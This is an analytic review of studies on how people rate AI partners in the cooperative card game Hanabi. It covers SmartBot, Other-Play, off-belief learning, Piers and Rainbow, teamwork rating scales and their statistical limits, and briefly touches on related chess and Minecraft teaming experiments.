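| "The agent is playing poorly." | – | < 0.001 | – |
| "The agent is not a reliable teammate." | – | 0.002 | – |
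| "I do not trust the agent." | – | – | – |

For the first five statements, experienced players rated Other-Play much more negatively than SmartBot, while novices rated the two about the same. Because the gap depends on who is playing, the effects of the agent in the second column are hard to interpret alone. The two weakest results in the last column, 0.024 and 0.039, also deserve some caution, because the researchers describe a correction for multiple tests only for the direct comparisons at the end.

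Siu and colleagues divided the participants by experience into 19 experts, who had rated themselves 6 or 7, and 10 novices. The novice label is loose, since it includes anyone who chose 5. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated SmartBot, but the experts rated Other-Play lower on all five statements. On four of them, the groups differed by more than one standard deviation, which is a large effect. However, Siu and colleagues treated the 87 ratings of each agent as independent in these tests, even though each person supplied three of them, so the results look more precise than they are.

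The direct comparisons favoured SmartBot more uniformly. On average, players preferred it, trusted it more, found it more reliable, understood it better and thought it had understood them better. The paper shows only that the group's average answers differed significantly from the neutral midpoint, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory went further in its news story, reporting that all 29 participants clearly preferred SmartBot.

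Players also judged SmartBot to be the better Hanabi player, although the two agents had similar scores. One overall impression may have influenced all of these answers. Trust is an example, because the agent, experience and the two combined had no significant effect on responses to the trust statement after each game. A player who doubts both agents can still say which one they trust more, so the comparison supports a relative preference for SmartBot but not the conclusion that people trusted it.

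The question about mental workload was the only one on which players showed no preference. Low workload usually counts in a partner's favour, but the players' comments suggest that with Other-Play it often meant they had become frustrated and given up. After the agent had failed to act on several hints, one player said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, experts were more likely to give up than other players. Someone who stops trying to coordinate has less to think about, so a low workload rating can mean either that the partner was easy to play with or that the player had given up.

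Jaime Peña, one of the researchers, recalled a participant who found SmartBot "dumb but workable". The same person thought Other-Play had shown that it understood the rules, but that its moves did not fit what a team looks like. The participant came close to accepting that Other-Play had a goal while denying that it was pursuing the goal *with* the player. This is one person's opinion, reported second-hand, and no statement in the questionnaire measured how many others shared it.

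### Why experienced players disliked Other-Play

Players' most concrete complaint was about ignored hints. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one player said of Other-Play. But Siu and colleagues did not report how often each agent acted on the hints it received, so we can't tell whether Other-Play ignored more of them than the other agent did. A player also can't easily tell whether a partner has ignored a hint or understood it differently.

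There is some reason to suspect the second. When Hu and colleagues played with one of their Other-Play agents, they noticed that it tended to use colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, or as the first half of a message that a later rank hint would complete. They found this easy to understand but not typical of experienced players. Someone who takes a hint about a specific card to mean "play it now" would misread the first kind of hint and probably be puzzled by the second. If the agent interprets hints the way it gives them, it will hold on to a card that the player has just asked it to play. It would then seem to be ignoring the hint, which would bother experienced players most because they have the firmest expectations. However, the version they played with lacked the additional prediction task, and nobody has published an analysis of the conventions used by the agent in the 2021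 experiment.

Siu and colleagues point to Other-Play's assumption that its partners have also been optimised for zero-shot coordination. People learn Hanabi differently, often agreeing on conventions before a game and discussing mistakes afterwards. But a false assumption about the partner can't be the whole explanation, because SmartBot makes a narrower one, that its partner is also SmartBot. More likely, SmartBot's conventions are closer to those of human players, so its false assumption did less harm.

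Players felt that SmartBot understood them better than Other-Play did, but SmartBot has no model of a human player. It interprets a hint correctly when the player happens to hint as SmartBot would. Other-Play learned its responses from the score and its prediction task, neither of which requires it to represent what a person intends. SmartBot's higher rating is therefore better evidence that it shares habits with the players than that it is better at grasping what they want.

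Confusing conventions should also lower scores, but the study found no clear drop with Other-Play. The agent may have made up for misunderstandings with strong play elsewhere, or the study may have been too small to detect a drop. Ross Allen, another of the researchers, predicted in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account that players would trust the agent if it could explain its strange moves afterwards, even if it kept making the same decisions. Testing this would help show whether players disliked the moves themselves or disliked not understanding them.

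Siu and colleagues explain the effect of experience with psychologist Gary Klein's theory that experts decide quickly by recognising typical situations. An unpredictable partner creates situations they don't recognise, which makes much of their expertise useless. The ratings fit this account. If experts were simply harsher judges, they should have marked SmartBot down too, but they did not.

The scores support the theory less well. Siu and colleagues note that experience correlated significantly with score in SmartBot games (0.247) but not in Other-Play games (0.188). This might suggest that experts could use their knowledge only with SmartBot, but the correlations are so close that the difference between them could easily be chance. The study also did not measure whether experts had tried and failed to recognise familiar patterns.

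About two thirds of the participants were experts, which may explain much of the overall preference for SmartBot. The preference was less clear in a larger experiment with 241 people, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), where the two agents received comparable teamwork ratings.

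## Eight Hanabi agents and what predicts their teamwork ratings

The 2021 experiment compared only two agents, so it could not show which features of SmartBot's play people liked. In their larger study, Siu and colleagues measured how a pool of agents behaved in games with one another, had 241 people play with eight of them, and looked for behavioural features that predicted the players' ratings. They hoped such features could eventually replace human judgement during training, which takes too many games for people to rate.

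Most participants came from a subject pool at MIT. They learned the rules on a website and had to pass a comprehension test. Each person then played four games with one randomly chosen agent and four with another, knowing them only as the "first bot" and the "second bot". The researchers analysed the last three games of each set. Players earned $5 plus $1 for every point of their average score.

After each set, players responded to eight statements on a seven-point scale. The teamwork rating is the sum of their answers to six of them:

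- "The bot and I have good teamwork."
- "I understand the bot's intentions."
- "The bot understands my intentions."
- "I trust the bot to do the right thing."
- "The bot is predictable."
- "The team would perform well in a future game."

This sum mixes goal attribution, understanding attribution and team evaluation with trust and predictability. The total of six seven-point answers can vary by up to 36 points, although the paper gives the range as 0 to 35.

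RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random, received the lowest ratings. Three agents trained with off-belief learning received some of the highest, which showed that people can prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one. The simplest of the three does not interpret its partner's choices, yet it did well on a rating that includes a statement about understanding.

### How off-belief learning treats a partner's moves

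In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) start from the difference between a hint's literal content, which they call grounded information, and the meaning a convention adds. Grounded information is true no matter who gives the hint, but a convention helps only if both partners follow it.

The method trains an agent to rely on grounded information alone, in four steps.

1. The researchers choose a starting policy, π₀. For the first level, π₀ picks moves at random, whatever cards the player can see.
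2. On its turn, the agent works out which cards it might be holding and how likely each possibility is, assuming that π₀ chose all the past moves. A random player would be just as likely to hint "green" about a useless card as about a playable one. The partner's choice of hint therefore tells the agent nothing, and only the literal content narrows the possibilities.
3. For each move it could make, the agent estimates the final score if both players follow the new policy, π₁, from then on.
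4. Training shifts π₁ towards the moves with the highest estimates.

Let τⁱ be everything player i has seen and done so far, and let τ be a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. The value that the agent assigns to its situation is

V^(π₀→π₁)(τⁱ) = E[ V^(π₁)(τ) ],

where V^(π₁)(τ) is the expected score from that point if both players follow π₁, and E averages over the complete histories that are possible according to step 2.

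Suppose no red card has been played, the agent's only red card is the red 1, and its partner hints "red". A human player would probably play the card. The level-1 agent learns only that the card is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if the agent can see no other red cards, it puts the chance that the card is playable at 30 per cent and will probably wait. If the partner instead hints "1s" at the start of the game, the agent can play the card immediately, because every 1 is playable then. The agent expects its partner to interpret hints literally too, so it learns to give hints that contain enough information to act on.

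Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, since the agent assumes its partner has played randomly so far but will play competently from now on. Hu and colleagues did this deliberately. An agent that also expected random play in the future would have little reason to hint, because it could not count on its partner to use the information.

Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to a single policy, so agents from separate training runs should play alike. In tests by Siu and colleagues, the level-1 agent averaged 21.3 points with a copy of itself and 21.2 with separately trained versions. A well-coordinated pair can therefore come within four points of a perfect score using only literal hints.

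Level 2 repeats the procedure with the level-1 policy as π₀. This agent interprets past moves as the choices of a level-1 player. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner has probably seen a reason not to make it. Siu and colleagues compare this with the first level of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know or want. They also tested a level-4 agent, trained with two more rounds of the procedure, which averaged 24.2 points when paired with a copy of itself.

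### Whether players thought the level-1 agent understood them

The level-1 agent has no representation of what its partner means by a hint, so players who agreed that it understood their intentions would be attributing to it an ability its design does not include. But Siu and colleagues report only the summed rating, not the answers to individual statements. Level 1 could therefore be among the highest-rated agents even if most players thought it did not understand them. For example, a player who answers 6 to five statements and 2 to "The bot understands my intentions" gives a total of 32, while a player who answers 5 to all six gives 30.

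The paper also groups the three off-belief agents together as highly preferred, without testing for differences between them. Comparing their ratings on the understanding statement would be informative, because they share a training method but only the higher levels draw conclusions from a partner's choices. If level 2 were rated clearly higher than level 1, players would have noticed a real difference. Equal ratings would suggest that players inferred understanding from something else, such as hints that were easy to use.

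Level 1's hints are probably easy to use, since a player can follow them without knowing any convention. But when someone hints "red" about a playable red 1, the agent may hold on to the card, which resembles the main complaint about Other-Play in 2021. Perhaps this bothered people less in 2025 because fewer of them were experienced players. That explanation is uncertain because Bard and colleagues observed that even beginners look for a purpose behind a hint.

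### Predicting the ratings from games between agents

Before any people took part, each agent in the pool played 125 games with every other agent. The table shows some of the measures Siu and colleagues calculated from games between agents. HolmesBot is one of the simpler rule-based programs from SmartBot's developer, and Any-Play is a learned agent whose training includes a reward for diversity.

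| Agent | Score with a copy | Score with unrelated agents | Action entropy | Instantaneous coordination | Turns spent discarding a card known to be playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomBot | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.91 | 0.02 | 4.1% |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.56 | 0.45 | 0.5% |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.4% |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 2.74 | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | 2.65 | 0.44 | 0.2% |
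| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 2.76 | 0.16 | 0.1% |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 2.82 | 0.27 | 0.1% |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 2.80 | 0.33 | 0.0% |

Action entropy measures how varied an agent's moves are. In two-player Hanabi there are 20 possible moves: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting any of five colours or five ranks. If an agent makes move x in a share p(x) of its turns, its entropy is

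H = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x).

The entropy of an agent's moves is 0 if it always makes the same move and about 3.0 if it makes all 20 equally often. Instantaneous coordination measures how much knowing one player's move reduces uncertainty about the partner's next move. It is 0 if the two moves are unrelated.

The next table shows how these and other measures correlated with the teamwork ratings. The last column excludes RandomBot, which is so unlike the other agents that it can produce or hide a correlation by itself.

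| Measure | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the person and the agent together | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Agent's score with separately trained versions (learned agents only) | – | 0.234 |
| Agent's score with unrelated agents | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| Action entropy | −0.086 | 0.301 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.517 | 0.332 |
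| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.421 | 0.166 |

With RandomBot excluded, the score a person reached with an agent accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in teamwork ratings. A game score ten points higher corresponds to a rating only about two points higher. Action entropy accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation and instantaneous coordination for about 11 per cent. An agent's score with unrelated agents has no significant correlation with its rating. Other-Play and Any-Play scored highest with unrelated agents but received low ratings, which contradicts an assumption in earlier research that people would prefer agents that can cooperate with many partners.

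Siu and colleagues conclude that people's scores with an agent predict their ratings less well than several measures that need no human players. But the comparison is uneven. A person's score is a noisy measure of how good the partner was, because it comes from only three games and depends partly on the cards. The measures of an agent's behaviour are averages over many games and are the same for everyone who played with that agent.

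That leaves only seven different values of action entropy once RandomBot is excluded. The three off-belief agents have the highest action entropy and the lowest instantaneous coordination. Since players also gave them some of the highest ratings, almost any measure that separates them from the other four will correlate with the ratings, whether or not players cared about it. The 241 participants gave about 480 ratings, enough to produce very small p-values, but more ratings of the same seven agents can't show which of their many differences mattered.

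Removing a single agent can change a result. For playing a card known to be unplayable, the correlation is 0.058 without RandomBot and −0.155 when HolmesBot is also removed. The figure for instantaneous coordination also benefits from a more flexible model. Siu and colleagues expected players to dislike both too little and too much coordination of this kind, so they fitted a curve with a peak in the middle, which can match seven values more easily than a straight line can.

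The score may matter more than the 4 per cent suggests. According to an appendix, people scored lower with Other-Play and Any-Play than with the off-belief agents, and scores and teamwork ratings followed similar patterns. The fair test would be the correlation between each agent's average score with people and its average rating, which the paper does not report.

Siu and colleagues suggest that varied moves may be a sign of a more sophisticated strategy, and propose including such measures in agents' training rewards. Action entropy would be a risky choice, since RandomBot has the most varied moves. The researchers recognise that their measures overlap too much to be analysed reliably all together.

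### Moves that players found questionable

Discarding a card one knows to be playable is nearly always a mistake, because playing it would score a point. According to Siu and colleagues, each additional percentage point of such discards lowers the teamwork rating by 9 points, about a quarter of the scale. But apart from RandomBot, no agent made this mistake in more than 0.5 per cent of its turns, so a one-point difference is larger than any observed among the other seven agents. Across their range, the fitted line falls by about 4.5 points. The two agents with the highest rates are HolmesBot and SmartBot, which differ from the learned agents in many other ways.

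More direct evidence comes from a button that players could click whenever they found their partner's last move questionable. The researchers deliberately gave no examples of such moves. Of the clicks after an agent discarded a card, 13 per cent concerned a card it had enough information to identify as playable. Of the clicks after an agent played a card, 43 per cent concerned a card it had enough information to identify as unplayable. Both mistakes were rare in games between agents, so players do seem to have noticed them. The paper does not report how often the mistakes occurred in games with people, so we cannot judge how strongly players reacted to them.

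Of the clicks after a discard, 87 per cent were about something else. Since players can see the agent's cards, some may have objected to moves that were reasonable given the information the agent had, such as discarding a playable card it had received no hints about.

### SmartBot and Other-Play in the larger study

In their 2025 paper, Siu and colleagues call the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play comparable and write that this largely agrees with their earlier results. It agrees with how novices rated the two agents in 2021, but not with the experts' ratings or with the direct comparisons, which clearly favoured SmartBot. The 2025 paper is also inconsistent, because an appendix describes the ratings of Other-Play and Any-Play as markedly lower than those of the other agents, including SmartBot.

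Players' inexperience is a likely reason for the weaker preference. Most participants in 2021 were experts, with a self-rating of 6 or 7. In 2025, 148 of 241 participants (61 per cent) rated their familiarity with the game below 4. The earlier study would have counted them as novices, along with anyone who chose 4 or 5. If inexperienced players hardly distinguish between the agents, a sample made up mostly of them should show a small average difference. Siu and colleagues note that they could use their data to analyse the ratings by experience, but they left this for future work.

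The 2025 design also made it harder to detect a difference between SmartBot and Other-Play. Every participant in 2021 played with both agents, whereas in 2025 most of those who rated SmartBot had never played with Other-Play. Eight agents form 56 ordered pairs, so on average only about four people played each one. Other-Play was added to the experiment late and had the fewest players. The summed rating may also have made the difference harder to see, because it includes trust, and in 2021 the trust ratings after each game did not differ significantly between the two agents.

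### When the result affects the ratings

Results can affect ratings much more than they did in Hanabi. In *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied teams of three people who had to find and defuse bombs in a simulation built on the video game *Minecraft*. An AI advisor followed their actions and sent them written advice about teamwork, such as how to divide the work. The analysis covers 1,095 missions by 276 people, some of whom took part many times.

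Afterwards, the players rated their team and the advisor. The team's score explained 28 to 40 per cent of the variation in team ratings beyond what members' measured skills explained. It never explained more than an additional 1.3 per cent of the variation in ratings of the advisor, including ratings of its trustworthiness. Bendell and colleagues suggest that players may not have seen the advisor as part of the team, or may not have held it responsible for the result. The score was also a poor measure of the advisor's quality, because the advisors did not defuse bombs and had no large effect on performance.

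A Hanabi partner makes half of the team's moves, so the result reflects the partner more than it would reflect an advisor. Still, the contrast suggests that the same result can affect answers about the team and answers about the agent differently. The teamwork rating used by Siu and colleagues includes both kinds of question. Its correlation of 0.203 with the score could come mainly from the statement about future performance. If so, the score would be even less related to whether players felt understood.

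In a small chess experiment, winners thought better of the AI partner itself. For *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025, revised 2026), Nargund, Caetano and colleagues recruited 21 members of a chess club to play a game in which two partners share each move. The "brain" chooses a type of piece, and the "hand" decides how to move it. On every turn, the participant picked one role and left the other to Maia, a chess program trained to predict human moves, including mistakes.

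Thirteen participants won and eight lost or drew. On a scale from 0 to 6, the winners rated the team's cohesion at 2.82 on average and the others at 1.94 (p = 0.025). Winners also gave higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and how well Maia's moves matched their own plans, but these differences were not statistically significant. The cohesion result is tentative because a standard correction for testing four scales would require a p-value below 0.0125.

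All participants had the same partner, Maia, so its design can't explain the differences, but its usefulness to them varied. The researchers fixed Maia's strength at a chess rating of 1500. The players' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, and each faced an opponent close to their own level. Maia was therefore far stronger than the opponent of a player rated 600 and much weaker than the opponent of a player rated 2000. Weaker players may have both won more often and had better reasons to praise Maia. The researchers' regressions included only the result of the game, so they can't separate the effect of winning from that of having a more useful partner.

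In interviews, some participants attributed bad intentions to Maia. One became convinced that it was deliberately playing worse as the game went on. Another noticed that it made both strong and terrible moves, and concluded that it could play well but sometimes chose not to. A simpler explanation is that Maia was trained to imitate human moves, and people of its strength also play unevenly. These participants saw Maia as a partner whose goals did not match theirs, so a low teamwork rating does not necessarily mean that a player sees the agent as a mindless program.

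### Human-like agents in place of human players

Experiments with hundreds of people are expensive and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers human-like agents as substitute partners. These agents first learned to imitate people from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games on hanab.live, then improved through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitated style.

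To test their own agent, researchers register the experiment in advance. The agent then plays 1,000 games with the human-like partners, and a public leaderboard lists its mean and median scores. In an optional second part, the agent predicts people's moves in games that the organisers keep private.

Neither part of the challenge measures how people experience the agent. In the study by Siu and colleagues, a player's score was a weak predictor of the rating that player gave. An agent's average score over 1,000 games is much less noisy than one person's scores over three games, so it might better predict the agent's average rating, but the challenge collects no ratings that could confirm this.

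The substitutes also represent a particular kind of player, since all the games they learned from follow the H-group conventions, a set of strategies popular on hanab.live. The two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released average 23.4 points, far above what most people in the earlier experiments scored with AI partners. An agent that does well in the challenge can cooperate with skilled players who use these conventions, but a beginner might still find it confusing.

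Even for skilled players, the substitutes may miss how people react when cooperation goes badly. Dizdarević and colleagues note that their agents consider the whole history of a game, so they can respond to a partner's unexpected moves. But Siu and colleagues argue that agents trained on human games probably don't reproduce how a loss of trust changes a person's effort or strategy. A substitute that keeps cooperating where people would give up, as some people did with Other-Play in 2021, could give an agent a higher score than it would get with real people.

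The prediction task comes closer to understanding, because an agent that can predict a person's moves has some model of how people play, though that model may still not capture what a particular partner is trying to do. One participant in the chess experiment felt that Maia "wasn't kind of understanding me," even though its developers had trained it to predict human moves.

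## Human and artificial Hanabi partners rated on the same team scales

In the Hanabi experiments described so far, players rated only AI partners, so it is hard to know how they would have rated a human partner. Attig and colleagues had 94 students play two games each with another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow, and rate all three on the same statements. Piers was rated close to the human partners, and Rainbow was rated far below both.

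The students took part for course credit and played in a web interface that let partners communicate only through the game's hints. They played with the human partner in one session and the two agents in another, in varying order. They didn't know during play whether their partner was a person or a program, but they learned this before each questionnaire. This can't explain the gap between Piers and Rainbow, because the students knew both were programs when they rated them. It may have affected the comparison with people, since a label alone could change how players rate a partner.

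### Two scales and the theories behind them

People use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate how well their partner could cooperate and how well it did. Attig and colleagues based the scale on joint activity theory, which Gary Klein and others developed to explain how people handle tasks that depend on both partners. According to this theory, partners need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions, and must be able to predict each other and influence each other's actions when conditions change. In Hanabi, common ground might include the understanding that a hint about a single card means "play it". A player who knows the partner shares this understanding can predict how the partner will respond to a hint and use hints to influence what the partner does.

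Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and Matthew Johnson used the theory to list eight qualities of a good partner, such as making its intentions obvious, signalling problems and responding to guidance. Attig and colleagues turned the list into 15 statements and later dropped one. Each statement begins with "I had the feeling that", because players have to infer many of these qualities from the partner's moves.

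The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether the player came to feel part of a team. It draws partly on evolutionary theory, in which a cooperative act is one where the actor gives something up and someone else benefits. It also draws on Bratman's early work on shared activity, from which Attig and colleagues take the idea that partners help each other do their parts and set aside personal goals that would interfere with the shared one. They call this joint commitment, but it doesn't include the obligation central to Gilbert's account.

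The scale has nine statements, three each about the team, the player's own contribution and the partner's contribution. Attig and colleagues included the player's own contribution because they believe a partner's efforts alone cannot make someone feel part of a team.

### How Piers and Rainbow choose their moves

*Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017) introduced Piers. On each turn, Piers goes down a list of rules and follows the first one that applies.

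1. If the deck is empty and the team has more than one life left, it plays the card most likely to be playable, however poor the odds.
2. It plays a card that is certain to be playable.
3. If the team has more than one life left, it plays the card most likely to be playable, provided the chance is at least 60 per cent.
4. If its partner holds a useful card, it names the colour or rank that the partner doesn't yet know.
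5. If fewer than four hint tokens remain, it gives a hint that lets its partner recognise a card as dispensable.
6. It discards a card that it knows can't be played.
7. It discards the card it has held longest.

Two further rules, a random hint and a random discard, cover turns on which none of these moves is available.

The first rule imitates people, who often gamble at the end of a game when they have nothing left to lose. Much of the rest comes from a simpler agent that Walton-Rivers and colleagues modelled on human play. That agent discarded cards at random, while its successors discarded the oldest card, which made them much easier to predict.

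Piers takes hints literally, like the level-1 off-belief agent. If a player hints "red" at the start of a game to point out a red 1, Piers keeps the card because the chance that it is playable is below Piers's 60 per cent threshold. Piers's rules contain no estimate of what the player wants and no plan that both partners have accepted.

Rainbow is named after a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm and learned Hanabi by playing with Piers. The agents in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) kept no history of the game beyond the last action. Such an agent has no record of its partner's earlier hints, so it can't adapt to a player's habits during a game or keep to an agreement from a few turns earlier.

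### How close Piers came to the human partners

The table gives average ratings for both scales and for some of their statements. Ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a midpoint of 3.5. Statements about human partners used "the person" instead of "the agent".

| | Human | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived cooperativity** | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| The agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve" | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
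| The agent's reactions were predictable | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| The agent "knew enough of my goals to collaborate with me" | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| The agent could detect difficulties on the way to the goal | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| **Teaming perception, all nine statements** | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| **Team statements** | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| "The agent and I were a team." | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| "The agent and I worked together towards a goal." | 4.9 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
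| **Partner statements** | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| "The agent supported me." | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| "The agent put aside its goals in favor of me." | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| **Self statements** | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| "I supported the agent." | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Rainbow scored at least one standard deviation below both Piers and human partners on the cooperativity scale and the composite teaming scale. Human partners scored slightly higher than Piers on cooperativity (d = −0.23, p = 0.021), where d is the difference in standard deviations and 0.2 usually counts as small. Their scores on the composite teaming scale did not differ significantly (t(93) = −1.94).

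Players may have felt less part of a team with Piers than with a person, even though the difference on the composite was not significant. The t value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.055 and a d of about 0.20, so the difference is nearly as large as the significant one on the cooperativity scale. The composite also includes players' ratings of themselves, which were slightly higher with Piers and so reduce the difference. Averaging only the team and partner statements gives about 4.6 for human partners and 4.2 for Piers, twice the difference on the composite. Attig and colleagues recommend reporting the three groups of statements separately, but they did not test the differences between partners for each group.

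Relative to human partners, Piers was rated highest on the statements about clear aims and predictable reactions, lower on knowing the player's goals, and lowest on detecting difficulties, where it trailed by 0.8 points. This fits its design. Piers follows a fixed list of rules, which makes it easy to predict, but none of the rules checks whether the partner is about to discard a card that the team can't replace. The paper reports no significance tests for individual statements, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

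Players still leaned slightly towards agreeing that Piers knew enough of their goals to collaborate. Their answer was reasonable if they meant the goal of scoring as many points as possible, which players share and Piers's rules serve. But if they meant what they were trying to achieve with a particular hint, they credited Piers with an understanding it doesn't have.

### Whether Rainbow simply played worse

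Rainbow's ratings could be low because its behaviour was hard to interpret, because its games went badly, or both. Attig and colleagues expected the first, reasoning that people would find Piers more transparent because its rules come from human strategies, whereas Rainbow learned its own. But they report no game scores for any of the partners. The abstract of their pilot study, *More than Task Performance* (Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2024), mentions differences between rule-based and learned agents on the two scales but gives no game scores either.

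Games between agents suggest that Rainbow probably did play worse. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, a Rainbow agent trained with Piers averaged 15.21 points with Piers but only 4.17 with a copy of itself, which it had not trained with. Piers averaged 17.06 with its own copy. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) found that most Rainbow agents learned to play well only with their training partners, although one training partner led to a much more general strategy. The students were also unfamiliar partners, but nobody had tested how well this agent would play with people.

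Players also rated Piers higher than Rainbow. The largest gap was in dependability, where Piers averaged 4.0 and Rainbow 2.1. Players also doubted that Rainbow had contributed to the common goal (2.6, compared with 4.4 for Piers). Attig and colleagues had expected low ratings partly because Siu and colleagues found in 2025 that players dislike moves that waste playable cards or lives.

Scores may not explain the whole gap in ratings. In the 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues, people preferred SmartBot to Other-Play despite similar scores. But Other-Play was a capable partner, while Rainbow may have seemed to the students more like an agent that moved at random. In the 2025 experiment, scores were more closely related to ratings when the analysis included such an agent. Comparing the ratings of games with similar scores would help separate the effect of scores from other explanations.

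The result is also weak evidence about learned agents in general. Rainbow was trained in 2020 with a single partner. By 2025, agents trained with off-belief learning were among the partners that players rated highest.

### Why players rated their own contribution the same

Players rated their own contribution at 4.5 to 4.7 on average, whoever their partner was. With Rainbow, they strongly agreed that they had supported the agent but disagreed that it had supported them.

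Attig and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have a flattering and fairly stable view of how cooperative they are. Alternatively, the ratings may be accurate, because Hanabi leaves players little choice about cooperating. A student who thinks poorly of Rainbow still has to give hints, play cards or discard, and each move affects the team.

Another of their studies gives some support to the second explanation. In it, 182 people used chatbots to check encyclopedia articles for errors and could decide how much effort to put in. Their answers to the three self statements were more consistent with one another than the Hanabi players' answers were. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and is usually considered acceptable at 0.7, was between 0.57 and 0.78, compared with 0.37 to 0.50 in Hanabi. But greater consistency doesn't show that people judged their contribution accurately.

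In games with Rainbow, players who thought the agent less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (a correlation of −0.36). With human partners, players who thought their partner more competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (0.33). Players may have blamed Rainbow for bad results and overrated their own contribution, or they may have done more of the work when the agent played badly. Counting each partner's useful hints and successfully played cards in the game records could help decide between these explanations.

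The self-ratings also contrast with the 2021 experiment, in which some players gave up on Other-Play. If many students had stopped trying with Rainbow, honest self-ratings should have fallen. Either few gave up, or those who did still saw themselves as supportive.

The flat ratings mean that contributing to a team isn't enough to make a person feel part of it. The study can't show whether contributing is necessary, as Attig and colleagues believe, because few players reported contributing little.

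### The statement closest to joint commitment

Of the three statements about the partner, "The agent put aside its goals in favor of me" is the closest to what Attig and colleagues call joint commitment. It received the lowest ratings of the three for every partner, including people.

The students also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Of the nine teaming statements, they were least confident about this one. Their confidence in it averaged more than two standard deviations below the mean for the scale and also varied the most.

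Attig and colleagues suggest that the statement may be impossible to answer in Hanabi. Both partners want a high score, so neither has a separate goal to put aside, only a plan. For example, a player who is about to play a card but sees that their partner may discard the team's last white 4 can give a hint to save it and play the card on a later turn. Piers never does this, because its rules always put playing a card that is certain to be playable ahead of giving a hint. But a student would have trouble noticing this in two games, and might not see it as the agent putting its goals first.

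The wording also differs from the theory, because the statement describes a partner who gives way to the player, while joint commitment in this sense requires both partners to put the *shared* goal first. Someone can give way without sharing a goal, as a waiter may when bringing whatever a guest orders.

Even so, the ratings were 3.7 for people, 3.1 for Piers and 2.2 for Rainbow, the same order as for the other partner statements. Players who were unsure what the question meant may have answered from their overall impression of the partner. For Rainbow in particular, answers to this statement were moderately related to the rest of the scale (0.58). The order is therefore weak evidence that players perceived different degrees of commitment.

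Players had similar trouble with a statement on the cooperativity scale about whether the agent could "realize that we had different approaches to achieving the goal." Of the 15 statements, they were least confident about this one, and Attig and colleagues removed it partly for that reason. Both statements ask players to judge how the partner views its own aims or approach in relation to the player's, which seems hard to do from moves in a card game, even when the partner is human.

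The question would be easier to answer if partners had aims that could conflict. In the study of chatbots, one version corrected errors as the user wanted but also simplified the text unasked, which interfered with the user's goal. A person working with this chatbot could judge whether it had put its own aim aside. Researchers could create a similar conflict in Hanabi by promising each partner a private bonus for cards of one colour, then watching whether a partner gives up the bonus to save the team's score.

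### What a high team rating for Piers measures

Players agreed almost as readily that they were a team with Piers, a rule-based AI, as with a human partner. If they meant that Piers was committed to acting with them, they attributed to it a joint intention that its rules don't contain. But they could also have been rating how well they and Piers worked together.

Players seem to have distinguished, as Gilbert does, between having the same goal as the agent and pursuing it together. Hanabi gives every pair the same goal, so if players had rated only that, Rainbow and Piers should have scored about the same for having "worked together towards a goal". Rainbow received 2.9 and Piers 4.5. However, an agent that repeatedly ruins a plan makes joint work feel unsuccessful, and this alone could lower the rating.

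The players' other answers support the team evaluation interpretation. After playing with Piers, their ratings on the team statements correlated at 0.73 with how competent they thought it was and at 0.59 with how warm it seemed. With human partners, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.49. Players appear to have judged people and agents alike largely by whether they played well. If the team statements mainly measured whether the partner seemed committed to the player, one might expect warmth to matter at least as much as competence. Attig and colleagues caution that answering the questions in one sitting may have inflated the correlations.

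Attig and colleagues note that both players implicitly agree to pursue the goal together by sitting down to play. Two students who do this plausibly have a joint commitment, even on Gilbert's account. Piers cannot make such an agreement, yet it scored only 0.3 points lower than the human partners on the team statements. Players may have mistakenly seen a similar commitment in Piers. Or the statements may hardly measure commitment, so that any partner who plays sensibly gets a high rating.

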